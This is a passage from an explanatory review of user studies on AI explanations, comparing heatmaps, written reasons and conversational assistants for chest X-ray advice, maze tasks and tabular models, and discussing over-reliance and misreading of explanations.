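Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings were associated with better predictions when the system was right and worse predictions when it was wrong. The explanations people find helpful may simply be the ones that persuade them the system is right.

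The experiment can't show whether text is better or worse than a heatmap, because no group saw text alone. The text was also unusual because the program selected it from people's descriptions of the photo, choosing those that matched the regions with the most attention. It therefore usually described the photo sensibly, which a model's own text may not do.

### X-rays with text, a heatmap or both

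Kayser and colleagues compared the forms directly in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written reason, and advice with both. The advice was always a single finding, such as pneumonia, which participants judged to be definitely present, maybe present or not present.

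The researchers selected cases so that the advice was right 70 percent of the time. They randomised the order of the conditions and promised double pay to the best fifth of participants. Although the same image classifier gave the advice every time, the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that their impressions of one explanation would not affect their impressions of the next.

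The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. A second network, trained on sentences from radiology reports, wrote the reasons, as in Park and colleagues' system. This network therefore generated reasons for whatever finding the classifier had suggested, right or wrong.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Medical correctness differs from faithfulness. A sentence can accurately describe a shadow in the left lung that has nothing to do with the suggested disease, so an explanation can be good when the advice is wrong, or poor when it is right. Kayser and colleagues counted explanation and advice as matching when right advice came with an explanation that scored in the upper half, or wrong advice with one that scored in the lower half.

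The main differences in participants' accuracy were:

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | text against both forms | −7.3 |
| Advice wrong | text against heatmap | −6.2 |
| Advice right, explanation poor | text against heatmap | +6.6 |
| Advice right, explanation poor | text against both forms | +5.7 |
| Explanation matches advice | both forms against no explanation | +6.3 |
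| Explanation matches advice | both forms against text | +7.1 |
| Explanation matches advice | both forms against heatmap | +4.5 |

Over all cases together, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

People agreed with the advice more often when it came with a written reason, which explains the results in the rows for text. They agreed in 67.3 percent of cases with text, compared with an average of 63.8 percent with the other explanations. Agreeing more often hurt them when the advice was wrong and helped them when it was right but poorly explained. The effect was strongest when wrong advice came with a fairly correct text. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree than without any explanation.

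The combination did best when explanation and advice matched, but hospitals cannot ensure that they match. Knowing whether a good explanation matches the advice requires knowing whether the advice is right, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. When the two did not match, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heatmaps and 3.9 points lower with the combination than without an explanation, although the second difference was just short of significance (p = 0.06). Gains in some cases and losses in others explain why the forms performed about equally overall.

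The comparisons between matching cases also involve somewhat different X-rays, because the radiologists rated each form separately and an image could have a good heatmap but a poor text explanation. The statistical model reduces this problem by accounting for differences in difficulty between images. Some effects were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, but the combination's advantage in matching cases remained.

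However, users on average ranked text first, with a mean rank of 1.85 out of 4, followed by the combination at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and heatmaps at 3.11. Slightly more users ranked the combination first than text (40.0 versus 38.9 percent). They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, even though the advice came from the same classifier.

Some of what people disliked about the heatmaps may have been useful. When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. Bright colours outside the lung are an obvious sign that something has gone wrong. Ratings for text, and for text and heatmaps combined, did not follow this pattern.

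The explanations added little time. Participants needed 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so adding a heatmap to text took only 0.3 seconds more.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues also found more over-reliance with text than with a visual explanation, in a task that needs no expertise. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In one condition, a highlighted line showed the path to the suggested exit. In another, a list next to the maze gave the same path in words, such as "left, up, right, up". Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

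In a comparison involving 340 people, over-reliance was lower when the path through a maze was highlighted than when it was written out, in both 25-by-25 and 50-by-50 mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference in over-reliance between the written path and no explanation. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two forms, because the 170 people in the highlight condition had already taken part in an earlier experiment and the researchers recruited the other 170 for the written condition.

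The researchers chose the written directions because they were hard to check. To find a mistake, a user has to follow dozens of instructions square by square, while a line through a wall is visible at a glance. The result therefore doesn't show that people handle words badly. Anyone could check a written sentence such as "the path crosses the wall just below the second exit" in seconds.

To explain their results, Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people check an explanation if doing so is much easier than solving the task and a correct answer is worth the effort. Their other experiments support this. Compared with a suggestion alone, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which are tedious to solve unaided. In the small ones, people could easily find the exit themselves. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

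In an exploratory experiment, colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall made the errors even more obvious, and over-reliance dropped to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and few real systems could offer it, since a program that can mark its own mistakes could also correct them.

Most explanations of a multimodal model are harder to check than a line drawn through a maze. A user can confirm that the suggested exit is right by checking that the line crosses no walls. When a model calls a meal unhealthy and the explanation highlights the sausage in the photo, the user still has to judge whether the sausage justifies the answer. Making that judgment tells the user little about whether the model used the sausage for that reason.

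### Chat as a source of explanations

Chat could reduce the effort of checking, because users can ask for exactly what they need. Three 2026 studies tested this in different ways, all with models that work on tables of data.

Nguyen and colleagues had 30 lay people answer nine multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier, once with the original TalkToModel and once with a version in which SimXAI handled the conversation. Both versions used the same classifier and explanation methods. Participants answered 92.1 percent of the questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0 percent with the original. They also needed fewer messages for each correct answer, 1.32 compared with 2.70. Four out of five participants preferred SimXAI.

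This is a large improvement, but it shows only that a chat that understands follow-up questions is better than one that often doesn't. Both systems were chats, so the experiment didn't test whether chat is better than a page of plots. Participants could also consult the chat while they answered, so the score measures how well they could retrieve information. They may have remembered little of it afterwards.

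In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on little data, and it made implausible predictions, such as more rentals in strong wind. Everyone saw plots of how each feature contributed to the model's prediction. One group could ask an assistant based on a language model about the plots, and the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers removed the chat before the test.

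Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance, and answered questions about how the model works and where it goes wrong.

| Measure | Chat | Fixed page | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) |
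| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about where it errs | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups beat the model, but none of the differences between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues would not expect a far larger sample to change this much, but their data don't rule out a sizeable difference. A rough calculation from their published test statistic suggests that chat could do anything from lowering the error by about 10 rentals to raising it by about 15, and the participants' error was only 21 rentals lower than the model's.

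The explanations may have contributed little to the success of either group. The study had no group without assistance, and the feedback alone could have taught participants when to correct the model. Participants also knew from everyday life that few people cycle in very strong winds. Many made only modest use of the available help, so the result may reflect how rarely people ask questions more than what they would learn from the answers.

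*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared chat with a dashboard of charts and sliders. Both gave access to the same heart disease classifier and explanation methods. The researchers recruited ten people with a healthcare background but excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of improper AI use or other cheating. With only five people left, the results are only suggestive.

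One task shows how an interface can lead people to the wrong explanation. Participants were asked which feature contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. When using the chat, four of the five named the top feature for that patient. When using the dashboard, all five named the feature that matters most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and two participants said they were unsure which one the question was about.

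The chat confused one participant about which model made the predictions. Asked to describe the predictive model, the participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, but a small decision tree made all the predictions. Someone who makes this mistake may trust a prediction because the chat sounds competent.

Participants rated the chat easier to use, clearer and easier to understand than the dashboard, by a median of two points out of five on each. Median ratings for trust and willingness to use the tool again were equal. All three participants interviewed wanted a tool that combines both. One added that a dashboard looks more professional in a clinic. This could well affect which tool a hospital buys, although it doesn't affect how well the tool explains.

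None of these three studies reports how often a chat led users to accept wrong advice. The concern is reasonable, since written reasons had this effect on the clinicians who read X-rays. Kruschel and colleagues cite earlier evidence of over-reliance among users of both dashboards and conversational assistants, and warn that fluent language could make users overestimate how well they understand a model.

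### Misreading an explanation

All the studies so far assume that people read the explanation correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption for highlighted words. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded to show its supposed importance to a model, and asked how important one of the words was on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading used random scores rather than scores from a real model, so the colour was the only information about importance that participants had.

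Their 7,500 ratings also depended on things that should not matter. People gave lower ratings to short words, perhaps because they have a smaller coloured area, and higher ratings in short sentences and to words with strong positive or negative meaning. Someone reading the shaded question "Is this a healthy meal?" might therefore overestimate the role of "healthy" compared with "is", even if both have the same shading. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length. This is a rare case where changing only the form of an explanation led to a clear improvement.

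People can also read an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. A steep curve means changing the feature would have a large effect. It doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the current score, but all nine used the curves to rank features by importance.

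One participant made the opposite mistake with feature scores, seeing that three features had counted against an applicant and concluding that those features' values had to go up. A heatmap can mislead in the same way. If the heatmap for the answer "no" highlights the sausage, a user may infer that swapping it for a carrot would change the answer, but the map alone doesn't show that.

Giving participants more explanations did not reliably help. When they saw three kinds side by side, some took the fact that the explanations seemed to agree as proof that their misreading was right. A chat that answered each question with a suitable explanation also often failed, because it never told participants why the earlier explanation could not answer their question. One participant read the correct feature importance scores but still believed that the most important features were those in another explanation,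 which listed the smallest changes that would raise the model's score.

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and then shows one that can. In an online study with 316 people, one third saw only an explanation, one third also used a reduced chatbot that explained the limit but didn't show another explanation, and one third used the full version. Participants with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

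Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chat. The explanation could not answer six of these, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this:

| Condition | Feature scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that explains the limit | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chat that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

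People who used the full chat also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. For feature scores, their accuracy on these was 80.4 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for people who saw only the explanation. They had evidently learned something about what the explanation covers. Caution alone might have raised their scores on the other six questions, by leading them to choose "cannot tell" more often, but not on these four.

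The chat groups also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes compared with 10, so some of their lead over the first group may come from the extra time. The two chat groups took about equally long, so the comparison between them is fairer. No group in the online study used an ordinary chat, so the only evidence that one would have done worse comes from the nine interviews.

### Why the results differ

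The studies seem to contradict each other on whether combining forms helps. Doctors did well with a heatmap and a sentence, at least when these matched the advice, and Park and colleagues' participants also judged a VQA system better with a map and a sentence than with a sentence alone. In the experiment by Alipour and colleagues, the participants who saw every form gained nothing from the extra ones. But they had to take in attention maps, highlighted objects, boxes, a graph and text for one answer, while the other two studies combined only two forms.

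Explanation quality varied even more. In the mazes, a wrong suggestion always came with a visible error, so a careful reader could catch it. The X-ray explanations could be accurate even when the diagnosis was wrong, so checking the text could make a careful reader more confident in the wrong diagnosis. The text could also describe the size, severity and certainty of a finding, which a heatmap can't show. Any effect that text had and heatmaps lacked could therefore come from this extra information, the confident tone of a radiology report, or the text format itself.

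The errors users can spot depend on what they know. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but only someone who knows where pneumonia appears on an X-ray can tell that a heatmap highlights the wrong place. The clinicians in the X-ray study knew enough to do this sometimes. Specialist radiologists might not need the explanation, and patients could hardly use it. Even within Barbu and colleagues' small group of participants, a physiotherapist struggled with statistical terms, while someone with public health training understood them easily but complained about the chat's layout.

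The dialogue studies differ in whether people could use the chat during the test. Participants could still use SimXAI while they answered, and the improvement was large. Kruschel and colleagues removed the chat before the test and found no advantage. Chat may therefore be good for looking things up but no better for learning. However, the effect of the full chat built by Xuan and colleagues lasted at least the few minutes until the test, perhaps because the chat corrected specific mistakes without users having to notice them first.

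How many errors over-reliance causes depends on the model's accuracy. When the advice was wrong, clinicians were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with both forms. If 30 of 100 suggestions are wrong, that means about two additional errors. If only 5 are wrong, it means fewer than one additional error per 200 suggestions, and clinicians' greater willingness to accept correct advice with text could easily outweigh that. These estimates assume that people would be just as careful with a better model. They might check less when errors are rare, and fluent text from a current multimodal model may persuade them more than the study's short sentences did.
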